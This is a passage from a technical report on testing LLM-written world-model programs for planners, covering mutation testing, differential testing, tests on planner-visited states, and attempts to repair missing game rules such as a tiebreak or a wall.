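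A majority vote among machine-written versions deserves less trust, given that nearly a third of the groups of three in the missile experiment voted for a wrong answer at least once. When versions disagree, checking the rules is safer. Suppose one program treats a player without a legal move as having lost, and another lets that player pass. If the rules cover this case, the tester knows which program to correct. If they don't, the rules text has a gap, which someone who knows the game can fill before a planner relies on either program's guess.

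### Telling a faulty model from a weak planner

Differential testing can also compare behaviour instead of individual predictions. When an agent fails at a task, the agent may be at fault, or the task may be impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for telling these cases apart. It generates varied environments and tasks, such as grids with lava in different places, and gives each task to both the agent and a separate search algorithm. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search finds a safe route, and to the environment if it doesn't. Attributing a failure to the environment is less certain, because the search has a depth limit and can miss a route that exists.

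AIProbe runs its search in a simulator and assumes the simulator is correct. If the simulator were a machine-written world model, AIProbe's verdicts could be wrong. For example, in the cart program without a wall, the search would find a route to the large reward at the far end, and AIProbe would report the failure to reach it as a fault in the agent.

If the planner can also search with the true rules, a tester can compare its results using those rules with its results using the machine-written program, as Lehrach and colleagues did in backgammon. If the planner does badly even with the true rules, it may be too weak for the task, and its poor results with the program would then reveal little about the program.

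## Mutation testing as a measure of what the tests miss

Replay tests, property checks and comparisons with a second version can all pass a faulty program, and a pass doesn't show which faults the tests would have caught. Mutation testing measures this. The tester makes copies of the program, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on these mutants. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, and it measures the quality of the tests rather than of the world model.

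### Five mutants of the counter game

A mutation operator is a rule for planting faults in a program. Most operators make tiny edits, such as changing a constant, swapping a plus for a minus, altering a condition or deleting a statement. In the earlier counter program, the player who takes the last counter wins. Suppose its acceptance test replays one recorded game, in which the players took 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 counters, and checks at each step that the program allows the recorded move and returns the recorded result.

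| Edit | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `(1, 2, 3)` becomes `(1, 2)` | Nobody may take three | Survives |
| `n <= state["pile"]` becomes `n < state["pile"]` | Nobody may empty the pile | Killed |
| `state["pile"] - n` becomes `state["pile"] + n` | The pile grows | Killed |
| `1 - state["player"]` becomes `state["player"]` when naming the winner | The wrong player wins | Killed |
| `state["pile"] == 0` becomes `state["pile"] <= 0` | None | Survives |

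The score is three out of five. The mutant that bans taking three survives because nobody took three in the recorded game, and adding a game in which someone does would kill it. The last mutant behaves exactly like the original because the pile never goes below zero, so no test can kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and excluding it makes the score three out of four.

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone usually has to read the surviving mutants. Researchers disagree about how much work this takes. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20 per cent of mutants are equivalent, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the share as negligible. In a game as small as this one, a tester can determine whether a mutant is equivalent by comparing it with the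 original in every reachable state.

Mutation operators can also change a simulation's rules instead of its syntax. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) had language models mutate four controllers built as state machines. In a fridge controller, for example, a mutant can reverse the condition for entering the "open" state. The language models generated mutants up to 13 times faster than a hand-built tool and produced fewer equivalent or duplicate mutants. Similar operators for a game could change who moves next, who gets the payoff or when play ends.

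### Whether planted faults stand in for real ones

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch small planted faults also catch real ones. Two assumptions suggest that they do. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so most real faults are small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most complicated ones.

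The best-known check of this is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014). They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by a test that exposed the fault. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the suite with the extra test should kill more mutants. It did for 262 of the faults, or 73 per cent.

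Some of this success comes simply from covering new code, because a test that runs lines no earlier test has run tends to kill many mutants, whatever else it checks. When the extra test ran no new lines, it killed additional mutants in only 59 per cent of cases, and the average gain was two mutants.

Just and colleagues also examined the 95 faults that had no link to any mutant. Stronger or new operators could have imitated 32 of them. For the other 63, more than a sixth of all the faults in the study, they found no suitable operator.

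A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), is less encouraging. It applied 31 operators to programs with 144 real faults. Only about 10 per cent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half the faults had no such mutant.

Mutants work better when they are modelled on real bugs. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up past bugs in similar code and has a language model plant a comparable one. They tested whether the tests that reveal a real bug also kill the mutants, and report a detection rate of 93 per cent across 1,991 Java bugs, compared with 58 per cent for an earlier language-model method. A tester of world models could build a similar collection from known failures, such as missing walls, missing joint limits and pieces that wrap around the edge of the board. Faults planted by hand may make tests look worse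 than they are, though, because Andrews (2005) found that they seem harder to detect than real ones.

Mutation testing's assumption that programs are nearly right is weaker for machine-written world models. Many of the game models that Djaffal and colleagues examined contained states that don't exist in the game, and no one-line edit of a correct program reproduces that error.

### Mutants written to get past the tests

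Testers can also use surviving mutants to decide what to test next. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that plants privacy faults in Meta's apps, keeps those that the existing tests miss, and writes new tests to kill them. It produced 571 tests from 9,095 mutants. Engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed, although they judged only 36 per cent relevant to privacy. According to *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), the approach also avoids the problem of equivalent mutants. Each new test comes with a mutant that it kills, and no test can kill an equivalent mutant.

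Kiele and colleagues showed the existing tests to a language model and asked for a fault that would pass them. They used 164 small programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval, with about eight tests each. To check whether a mutant that passed was a real fault, they ran it on EvalPlus, which has 80 times as many tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 144 mutants that passed the original tests and failed the larger set. It produced 20 such mutants when it couldn't see the original tests. Of the mutants from a conventional rule-based tool, 4.4 per cent passed the original tests and failed the larger set.

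Some mutants also passed the larger set of tests. One of the researchers read 65 of these, from HumanEval and a second benchmark, and judged 49 to be real faults and 9 to be equivalent to the original program. One of the faults, in a program that counts how often one string occurs in another, was missed because no test tried an empty string. The other seven mutants changed behavior that the task description left unspecified. One description asked for a program to merge three dictionaries but didn't say which value to keep when two of them share a key.

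The same request could work for a world model. The tester would give a language model the rules text and the recorded games, and ask for a program that reproduces every record but plays a different game. Each success would identify something the recordings do not determine, and where the rules text has a gap, the tester would ask someone who knows the game. The experiments above used short, self-contained functions, so it is unknown how well this would work for games.

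The expected results in the new tests should come from the true environment or its written rules. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets two language models against each other, one writing mutants and the other writing tests to kill them. This raised the fault detection rate by 8.6 per cent over the best rival method, but the loop treats the current program as correct. If a world model wrongly declares a draw at the move limit, such a loop could produce a test that expects the draw, and the corrected program would then fail that test.

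### Altering recordings instead of code

Some simulations come as files that a tester can run but not edit. In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026) tested one that models the oil cooling of a ship's engine. A test scenario changes an input, such as the engine load, and checks how the outputs respond, for instance whether the oil temperature settles back to its set value. To make mutants, they altered the recorded outputs by replacing a stretch with random values, splicing two recordings together, mirroring a value or changing it slightly.

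This gave 70 mutants. The scenarios an expert wrote by hand killed 48 (a score of 0.685), and six scenarios from GPT-4.1 killed 47 (0.67). Mughees and colleagues conclude that both sets detect faults equally well. The evidence is thin because it covers one fairly simple system and an expert had reviewed the machine-written scenarios. Without that review, only 47 per cent of the generated scenarios were valid on average.

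For world models, the mutation score can't reveal that a scenario is missing, because an altered recording contains only situations that the scenarios reached. The score measures how tightly the checks constrain those situations. If no recorded cart reaches the wall, for example, altering the recordings will not reproduce the error of a model that omits the wall.

### Deleting and inserting rules in the army game

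A code world model is easy to edit, so its mutants can be real changes to the rules. In the army game with the tiebreak, 5.2 per cent of Aguilar Martín's random games reached the move limit, and 2.53 per cent did so with unequal armies. These figures let us calculate how often several mutants would survive a replay of 40 random games.

| Mutant | Random games that reveal it | Chance of surviving 40 games |
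|---|---|---|
| Capturing the general doesn't end the game | 95% | about 0% |
| Move limit is 101 instead of 100 | 5.2% | 12% |
| Equal armies at the limit: player 0 wins | 2.7% | 34% |
| Tiebreak deleted | 2.53% | 36% |
| Tiebreak reversed, so the smaller army wins | 2.53% | 36% |

Deleting the tiebreak and reversing it produce wrong results in exactly the same games, so a replay test always kills both mutants or neither. Counting them separately makes the mutation score seem to rest on more evidence than it does. They differ in the harm they do, because the reversed tiebreak gives the win to the smaller army and so rewards a planner for losing its own pieces.

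All five mutants start from a complete program. If the language model never wrote the tiebreak, the program has no tiebreak branch to delete. The tests might then kill every mutant and score 100 per cent even though the tiebreak is missing, because each mutant changes a rule that the program contains. Checking that the tests run every line doesn't reveal the omission either, because the missing rule has no lines to run.

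The tester can instead insert plausible extra rules, such as a win for the larger army at the move limit, a draw when a position occurs three times, or an end to the game after 40 moves without a capture. If a recorded game triggers an inserted rule that the real game lacks, the record contradicts the mutant and kills it. If the real game has the rule, the record contradicts the original program. If no recorded game triggers the rule, both versions pass and the recordings can't show whether the rule exists, so the tester can ask someone who knows the game.

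Inserting rules into the program also shows how rare a rule can be before the tests miss it. For a replay of random games, the formula for the miss probability gives this limit, but no such formula covers a suite that mixes recordings, properties and boundary cases. For such a suite, a tester can insert increasingly rare rules and see when the suite stops catching them. The result applies only to rules like the ones the tester thought of.

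### A function that no test runs

A test suite can also leave a whole function unchecked. Aguilar Martín shows this with masked tic-tac-toe, which follows the usual rules except that neither player can see the centre square, even after someone has played there. A language model wrote one program from the complete rules and another from a text that required an observation function but didn't explain what is hidden.

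| Rules text | Correct transitions | Correct observations | Correct inferences about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the masking rule | 100% | 2% | 18% |

The program written without the masking rule shows the centre square to both players. A transition test can't detect this, however many games it replays, because each record contains only the full state, the action, the full next state and the reward. Hiding a square changes what the players know but not what happens on the board, so ordinary and masked tic-tac-toe produce identical records. Catching the error requires records of what each player saw, like those Lehrach and colleagues keep for their card games.

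Crashes can go unnoticed in the same way. The inference functions in Aguilar Martín's experiments kept crashing in three games, even with complete rules. They crashed because the prescribed interface had a parameter called `observation`, which was also the name of a function the code needed to call. The transition test never runs the inference function, so it would have passed these programs.

A crude mutant exposes such gaps even if the tester doesn't know about the masking rule. The tester replaces the body of each function in turn with a line that returns nothing. If every test still passes, no test depends on that function. This mutant survives a transition test of any size, whereas more random games would eventually catch the deleted tiebreak.

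### Weighting mutants by what they cost the planner

A mutation score counts every mutant equally, although some harm a planner far more than others. Suppose a suite kills 99 of 100 mutants of the army game and misses only the one with the tiebreak deleted. The score is 99 per cent, but a planner using the surviving mutant loses 0.091 of a game on average.

One remedy is to weight each mutant by its play cost, counting negative costs as zero:

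weighted score = total play cost of the killed mutants / total play cost of all mutants.

This proposal is untested, but it can be tried out on the cart experiments, which measured how much planted faults hurt play. The table groups five of those faults as one set of mutants, although they come from slightly different versions of the cart. It shows the two usual outcomes of a test with 40 random play-throughs. About one test in three includes contact with the wall.

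| Mutant | Weight | Test with wall contact | Test without wall contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at 8 missing | 1.03 | Killed | Survives |
| Drag 3% too high | 0 | Survives | Survives |
| Drag twice as high | 0 | Killed | Killed |
| Mild slow zone missing | 0 | Killed | Killed |
| Strong slow zone missing | 0 | Killed | Killed |
| **Raw score** | | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Weighted score** | | **100%** | **0%** |

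If the test misses the one fault that ruins the planner, the raw score falls by only 20 points, but the weighted score falls to zero.

But the weighted score can mislead too. Suppose each of the 99 killed mutants of the army game is a gross fault with a play cost of 0.4. Their weights add up to 39.6, against 0.091 for the surviving tiebreak mutant, so the weighted score is 99.8 per cent, higher than the raw score. Gross faults have high play costs and are easy to catch, so they can keep the weighted score high even when the tests miss a rare fault that matters.

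It is therefore more useful to list the surviving mutants by how much they harm play, worst first. This also saves work, because nobody has to measure the harm from mutants that the tests have killed. The measurements can take many games. Aguilar Martín's figure for the missing tiebreak took 4,800, although a run of 360 had already given a rough estimate of 0.117.

Logging the planner's queries can shorten the list of surviving mutants before any matches are played. While the planner plays with the original program, the tester also runs each surviving mutant on the same queries and counts the games in which any of its answers differ from the original's. The query-hit bound makes that share of games an upper limit on how much the mutant can worsen the planner's play. The same games can be used for all the mutants.

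The limit is less useful for weighting faults. Doubling the cart's drag changes the next speed by 3 per cent of the current speed, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.01 when the current speed is above a third of a unit. A planner that tries full thrust simulates such speeds at every decision, so this harmless fault would get the same weight as the missing wall.

Any such ranking applies to only one planner. The missing wall didn't hurt the cross-entropy planner's performance, because its search rarely got that far. The ranking also depends on the rules used for the matches. If the true rules aren't available, the tester must use the unmutated program instead, and the ranking then leaves out the effect of any rule missing from that program.

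Some mutants matter so much that an average score should not hide whether the tests kill them. Sion and April's example release conditions for a service that stores private documents require the tests to kill every mutant of the code that checks who may read a file. For a game, a tester could require the same for every mutant that changes who wins.

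## Testing on the states the planner will visit

A sample of random games can miss a rule that a planner runs into often. The direct remedy is to let a planner play some of the test games. Aguilar Martín uses a reference planner, which searches with the true rules instead of the program under test. The sample mixes the planner's games with random ones, and the program has to be right on both.

### What a mixed sample guarantees

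Suppose each test game comes from the reference planner with probability λ and from random players otherwise. Let μ_ref be the probability that one of the reference planner's games meets an error in the program, and μ_rand the same probability for a random game. A test game then reveals an error with probability

λ · μ_ref + (1 − λ) · μ_rand.

The certificate for random games, μ ≤ ln(1/δ)/N, works for any fixed way of producing independent test games. After N games without a mismatch, the whole sum is therefore at most ln(1/δ)/N, with confidence 1 − δ. Neither part can be negative, so the first part alone is within the same limit. Dividing by λ gives

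μ_ref ≤ ln(1/δ) / (λN).

In Leduc poker, 8,000 random games gave no usable bound for skilled play. If the reference planner plays half of them (λ = 0.5), λN is 4,000, and at most 0.075 per cent of the planner's games meet an undetected error, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound for random games doubles from 0.037 to 0.075 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the bounds would be 0.37 per cent for the reference planner and 0.042 per cent for random play.

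The guarantee covers only the planner that played the test games. For any other player, only the random games provide a bound, and the worst-case factor of 6,561 for Leduc again makes that bound useless.

The planner that will use the program can reach states that the reference planner never visits, even if both run the same search algorithm, because it plans with the program's predictions, which may be wrong. In the cart experiments, for example, the reference planner used the true rules and always drove away from the wall, so its episodes would not have revealed that the wall was missing from the program.

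Testing the program on every query from the reference planner's search, as well as on the moves the planner makes, closes this gap. The planner's candidate plans always include full thrust to the right, which runs into the wall in simulation, so the test reveals the missing wall at the first decision.

This version gives a guarantee for the planner that will use the program. By the query-hit bound, the planner's average loss from using the program is at most the share of games in which its search meets an error. That share is the same whether the planner searches with the true rules or with the program. If the program answers every query from 300 reference games correctly, then with 95 per cent confidence the share is at most 1 per cent, and the planner loses at most 0.01 of a game on average by using the program. The argument combines two of Aguilar Martín's results and requires the same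 opponent and the same amount of search in the test as in use. The test is also strict, because the program fails if it gives one wrong answer in an imagined line of play, even if that answer would never change a move.

### Beacon

Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show how badly a purely random test can fail. Each of the two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, drawn at random. They take turns choosing 0 or 1 until each has moved eight times. A type 0 player must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a type 1 player must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a wrong move loses the game at once. If both survive, each guesses the other's type in a last round. If only one guesses right, that player wins; otherwise the game is a draw.

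Competent players know their own type, so they always survive, and each player's first move reveals their type. Two competent players therefore always reach the last round, guess correctly and draw. A random player has an even chance of losing on every move, so random games last about two moves on average, and only one in 65,536 (2¹⁶) reaches the last round.

The program's inference function must infer the opponent's type from the moves so far. Aguilar Martín wrote one by hand that is correct until the last round and then returns the opposite type. It passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games. A planner using it then played 1,200 games against a planner with the correct function and lost every one. When both planners had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

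The same planner draws every game once its inference function is correct, so a weak planner can't explain the losses. Aguilar Martín checked all eight cases (four combinations of types in two seating orders), and the incorrect function worsens play by exactly ½.

Changing the number of moves shows how quickly a random test stops working. Each row assumes a test of 2,000 random games.

| Moves per player | Random games that reach the last round | Chance that the test misses it | Expected harm |
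|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 0.04% | 0.000 |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 61% | 0.307 |
| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 97% | 0.485 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99.8% | 0.499 |

Beacon is an artificial game with a planted fault, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common. In one attempt, a language model wrote the six-move version from the complete rules. After ten rounds of repair, the program got 45.6 per cent of transitions right, so any reasonable test would have rejected it.

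### Three tests of the same fault

Aguilar Martín ran three tests on the faulty inference function for the eight-move game.

| Test | Checks | Mismatches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 8,156 | 0 | Accept |
| 1,999 random games and 1 reference game | 8,190 | 4 | Reject |
| Search through the true game | 34 | 2 | Reject |

The single reference game reaches the last round, where two positions occur, one before each guess. The test checks both players' inferences in each position, and all four inferences are wrong.

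One game was enough to find this fault only because the reference planner encounters it in every game. With λN = 1, the mixed-sample bound is about 3, so it guarantees nothing. If a fault came up in a tenth of the planner's games, a single reference game would miss it 90 per cent of the time, and a tester would need 29 games for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

The search doesn't need a planner. It explores the true game from the start, always continues from the deepest position it has found, and compares both players' inferences at every step. After 16 safe moves it reaches the last round, the 17th position, where it finds the two wrong answers and stops.

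Beacon is unusually easy for this search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one move that continues it from each position. If both moves kept the game going, there would be 65,536 ways to reach the last round. The search would still immediately find a fault common to all of them, but it might try every other sequence before finding a fault that follows only one. In the army game, such a search would soon reach the move limit and then keep trying variations of one game's final moves. If the armies in that game were equal and no capture was possible, the search could run for a long time without exposing the missing tiebreak. When a search stops early without finding a mismatch, the model could still be wrong in positions the search didn't reach.

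### Who should choose the test states

In Beacon, Aguilar Martín never used the faulty program to generate test positions, because those positions could have missed the program's own errors. This can happen when an error is pessimistic. For example, the counter program omits the option of taking three, so its planner never tries it. A planner with the true rules takes three when that wins, which exposes the omission.

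The reverse happens with an optimistic error. A planner whose program omits the wall drives into it, while the reference planner avoids it. To find where a planner would exploit the program's errors, a tester has to let the planner plan with the program and then carry out those plans in the true environment.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) applies this kind of test to neural world models that predict a compressed representation of the scene. On two navigation tasks and one with a robot arm, a cross-entropy planner searched for 30 rounds with 300 action sequences in each. After every round, the experimenters ran its current plan in the simulator, always from the same starting state, and compared the predicted cost with the true cost. Longer searches could end in plans that had a low predicted cost but failed in the simulator, sometimes on problems the planner had solved in an earlier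 round. No score they tried reliably separated these failures from successes. A tester should therefore give the planner as much search in the test as it will have in use, and judge its plans by their results in the true environment.

The army game gives some evidence about both sources of test games. A program without the tiebreak scored 100 per cent on random games. When Aguilar Martín added games by competent planners, about two of the new transitions depended on the tiebreak, and the score fell to 99.96 per cent. Games that planners using the faulty programs played against themselves added 11 such transitions over three rounds. Both sources exposed the fault, but only because the test required a perfect score. With a pass mark of 99.9 per cent, the program would have passed on the sample that included competent planners' games.

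Reference games can also miss the tiebreak, because evenly matched planners tend to reach the limit with equal armies. Giving one side much less search should produce more games that end with unequal armies.

A tester can also use an adversary, a search that earns a reward whenever the program and the true environment disagree. It looks for both optimistic and pessimistic errors. In smooth models, the disagreement often grows gradually and can guide the search. A missing wall causes no gradual disagreement, so the adversary still has to reach it by luck or by trying extreme actions. The adversary also earns rewards for harmless differences, such as the moves that the tic-tac-toe program listed for finished games. Games from the two planners help identify these, since a difference that neither planner queries can't affect their play.

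### Fitting models to the planner's own path

The idea of taking data from the planner's own path predates machine-written programs. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to fit a model that a controller will rely on. An engineer might fit a helicopter model to an expert's flights and compute a controller from it. The controller then flies the helicopter into situations that the expert avoided, where the model is poor. If the model underestimates how bad those situations are, the controller can steer toward them.

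For a model fitted once, their bound on the controller's performance contains a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often the controller takes an action in a given state and how often that pair appears in the data. If a step makes up 0.1 per cent of the data but 50 per cent of what the controller does, its ratio is 500. A model that is wrong only about that step has an error rate of 0.1 per cent on the data and 50 per cent in use.

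Ross and Bagnell's method works in rounds:

1. Compute a controller from the current model.
2. Collect new data, half by running this controller and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights.
3. Fit the model again to all the data so far, and repeat.

The bound then no longer includes the controller's mismatch factor. It is the error of the best available model on the combined data, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the exploration data cover the behaviour of a good controller. If the method still fails to find a good controller, no model of the chosen kind fits the combined data well, and the engineer needs a different kind of model.

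They tested this on a simulated helicopter with four controls and a state described by 21 numbers. It had to hover, and then to circle a point with its nose towards the centre. Whichever of three exploration sources they used, the method did better than a single fit. In each hovering experiment, the single fit worked well with only one of the three. The method also eventually outperformed the expert controller at hovering.

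An earlier method used the expert's flights in the first round and only its own controller's flights after that. It improved at first and then stalled, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to not collecting more exploration data. They use equal amounts of exploration data and controller data because a small share of exploration data has little influence on the fit.

A mixed test sample with λ = ½ uses the same approach, and the stalled method shows the risk of testing only on the planner's own games. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because it covers only models fitted well to the combined data, and a language model given such data may fail to correct its program.

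### When a plan fails

A plan is a prediction that certain actions will lead to the goal, so carrying it out tests the program. If the program and the environment are both deterministic, and a plan reaches the goal in the program but not in the environment, the program must have made at least one wrong prediction. Comparing the predicted and observed states after each action identifies the first wrong prediction and the state and action that produced it.

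A successful plan is weaker evidence that the model is correct, because it tests only the steps taken. In a game, the tester has to compare the model's predicted states with the actual ones rather than rely on the result, since a player with a perfect model can still lose.

A search that finds no plan is also harder to interpret. The program may lack a move that exists, or the task may be impossible. Mehta and colleagues built AIProbe to tell such cases apart. It only sends sequences of actions to a trusted simulator and observes where they lead, so it works even if nobody can read the simulator's code.

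*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that learns from failed plans. The agent's program must reproduce every step the agent has recorded, and it must predict that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. The paper calls the second condition optimism. If two programs fit the data and only one predicts that the agent can reach a reward, the agent adopts that one and tries its plan. The plan then either earns the reward or produces an observation that contradicts the program.

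Before the agent has earned any reward, this condition makes the language model write an invented one into the program. If the goal is to open a door with a key, the program might give a reward for touching the key. Touching it may turn out to earn nothing, but the agent has made progress towards opening the door.

Tang and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach its goal. D is the greatest distance between any two states, counted in steps along the shortest route. K is the size of the largest set of observations such that, for each one, some program gets it wrong and all the others right. Each failed plan takes at most D actions and adds an observation that the earlier ones did not determine. This can happen at most K times. With D = 20 and K = 9, the limit is 200 actions. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, an optimal planner, and a language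 model that always finds a program meeting both conditions.

Optimism counteracts some pessimistic errors. If a program contains an imaginary wall that blocks every route to the goal, it fails the second condition, and the language model has to revise it. An imaginary wall that blocks only the shortest route can go uncorrected, because the program still contains a longer route. The agent then reaches its goal, which is all the theorem guarantees, and never learns that the program is wrong about the shortcut.

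In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent built its program within the first 50 actions. Neural networks trained by trial and error took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The optimism condition made little difference in Sokoban because the game gives frequent rewards that random moves also find. Tang and colleagues report that the condition can cut the number of actions needed by orders of magnitude when rewards are rare.

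Testing by acting suits environments where failure does little harm, because an optimistic agent deliberately tries what it hasn't verified. This is harmless in a puzzle but could destroy a real helicopter.

### Why write a model if the true one is available?

Most of these tests need the true environment or a trusted simulator. In most of the experiments so far, the planner could have used that environment or simulator directly, so the machine-written program was unnecessary. In the software-team world of Schwoebel and colleagues, for example, the planner could search with the true rules. The program's equal score shows that it was accurate but does not show that it was needed.

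Planning usually takes far more predictions than testing. In the ten-game experiment, the planner could simulate 10,000 endings before a single move. If each ending takes 30 predictions and a trusted simulator needs a second for each prediction, choosing one move takes about three and a half days. Playing 300 test games of 60 moves each on the same simulator takes five hours. A program can make the search fast enough to be practical. Schwoebel and colleagues' planner, for example, planned a whole 12-step episode in 0.03 seconds.

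A planner can't search directly in some environments, however fast they run. Ross and Bagnell distinguish systems that a tester can set to any state from those that only run forward from a start state. A search has to return to the same state many times to try different actions, which a real robot or a game server usually doesn't allow. A tester can still check a model's predictions against such a system.

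A reference planner is hardest to run in these cases because it would also have to search in the slow or forward-only environment. The tester can instead let the planner choose moves with the finished program and play them in the true environment. If 300 such games contain no wrong prediction, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of the planner's games contain one. This test covers the steps the planner takes, but not the opportunities it misses because of a pessimistic error. Recorded games by skilled people can replace the reference games and partly fill that gap, and the mixed-sample bound then applies to how those people play.

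When real actions are limited, the tester can save them for the predictions that a plan depends on. An agent may need as few as the 50 actions WorldCoder used in Sokoban if the language model already knows a similar game, but it may need many more in an unfamiliar system.

Even with no access at all, a tester can use a planner to find errors that someone can recognise on sight. Lutter and colleagues looked at the plans their planner made inside the learned models and saw the ball pass through the cup and the humanoid float in mid-air. A tester can automate this by checking that every state in the planner's simulations obeys set rules, for example that the ball stays outside the wall of the cup. The tester would still miss an omitted rule that leaves every simulated state looking plausible, like the army game's tiebreak.

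## Repairing a model that fails a test

In the tree-shaped repair loop that Lehrach and colleagues prefer, each request to the language model contains one program and the error from one failed test. A single failure rarely determines the rule behind it, so the new version may fit only the recorded cases. In one of Aguilar Martín's cart experiments, the program lacked a wall at position 4, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote a correction that amounts to this:

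```python
if abs(x - 4) <= 0.15 and abs(v) <= 2.5:   # position and speed after the step
    return (4, 0)
```

These lines stop a slow cart that ends its step close to the wall, but a fast cart still goes through it. The correct condition is `x >= 4`. The program got 97.4 per cent of the recorded steps right but failed the test. If every recorded collision had involved a slow cart, the program could have passed.

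### Teaching the tiebreak by example

In the army game, a program without the tiebreak declares a draw at the move limit when the larger army should win. Aguilar Martín tried to repair such programs with examples of the tiebreak, while leaving it out of the rules text. The examples came from games played by competent planners, from games that planners played with the faulty programs, and from constructed positions just before the move limit. In a control, the rules text included the tiebreak.

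| Evidence given to the language model | Steps showing the tiebreak | Accuracy | Rule learned | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 100% | No | 0.28 |
| Competent planners' games added | about 2 | 99.96% | No | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of the faulty programs' own games | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7% | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| Selected steps from real games (GPT-5.4-mini) | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.35 |
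| Selected steps from real games (GPT-5.4) | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.42 |
| Constructed positions (GPT-5.4-mini) | 120 | 91.6% | No | 0.35 |
| Constructed positions (GPT-5.4) | 120 | 0.4% | No | 0.05 |
| Constructed positions and complete rules text | 120 | 100% | Yes | 0.53 |

The win rates are against a planner with the true rules, so 0.50 is an even match. The accuracy range for the three rounds leaves out one round in which the program got nothing right. The tiebreak decided 115 of the 120 constructed positions.

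More examples made the fault easier to detect but didn't lead to a repair. With the complete text, the first program was already correct.

Each row comes from a single synthesis run and 30 or 40 games. With a win rate of 0.28 over 40 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.43, so we can't use the table to rank the kinds of evidence. The "rule learned" column is more reliable, because Aguilar Martín read the code to see whether it contained the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín blames GPT-5.4's collapse to 0.4 per cent on the constructed positions, which don't arise in real play. But a program with the tiebreak reproduced such positions perfectly, so they don't conflict with the rules. One run also can't show how often such a collapse happens.

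A larger experiment used repeated runs instead of single ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each wrote 20 programs from batches of 40 games, 20 from batches of 120 and 20 from batches of 200, with a new batch after every repair. None of the 120 programs contained the tiebreak. With batches of 200, a run could include about 1,400 games, and the tiebreak would decide about 35 of them. No GPT-5.4 program in that setting ever reached 100 per cent on its tests, so the tests did contain evidence of the missing tiebreak.

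### What the failure messages left out

Aguilar Martín later found that hardly any of this evidence had reached the language models. The failure messages had a heading for expected and actual values, but the lines below it contained neither, and the software cut each line off at 200 characters. The first prompt showed only the first 30 recorded steps, so it didn't show the tiebreak, which can't apply before the 100th move.

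Aguilar Martín corrected the messages and repeated the experiment with batches of 200 games, this time with six programs from each model. A message could now show that the correct payoffs were 1 and −1 where the program had returned 0 and 0. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak, and nine reached about 99.9 per cent, failing only on the steps that depended on it. The other three ended between 11 and 59 per cent.

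These 12 runs are better evidence about the language models than the 120 before them, which mainly tested a faulty prompt. But 12 is a small sample, and even with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 22 per cent. The rerun didn't cover the repairs in the table, so those repairs remain weak evidence of what a language model can infer from a clear example.

The rules text may have been part of the problem. In one of Aguilar Martín's two runs with Claude Sonnet, the model noticed the mismatched payoffs but concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification" and left the program unchanged. When the text and the recordings conflict, a language model has to choose which to follow, and a prompt that gives the recordings priority might change the result.

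### Walls learned, patches not

On the cart and the pendulum, the same two OpenAI models usually did infer the missing rule. The text left out the wall or stop, and the failure messages included the expected values from the start. In 105 of 111 attempts where the recordings contained a contact, the model wrote the exact rule, such as `if x >= 8: return (8, 0)`. Many attempts shared random seeds. Grouping them by system and seed gives 56 groups, and in 50 of those groups every attempt succeeded.

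Two of the six failures were narrow corrections like the one for the wall at position 4, and the test rejected both. The other four programs had the correct stop but also an invented one on the opposite side of the pendulum. All four passed because the pendulum never reached that side in their recordings.

For the sticky patches on the plane, however, no program had the right region in 156 attempts with recordings that contained a contact. The attempts used only 20 random seeds, so a success rate of up to about 17 per cent per sample is still possible. Half of the 76 programs for circular patches had a straight wall instead of a circle, often at the patch's edge. Such a wall explains why the probe stopped there, but it also blocks the free space above, below and behind the patch.

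The recordings often contained enough information to find the nearer patch. When a probe stops dead, the known equations of motion give the point where it would otherwise have landed, and that point lies inside the patch, usually near its edge. A circle with centre (p, q) and radius R satisfies

x² + y² = 2p·x + 2q·y + (R² − p² − q²).

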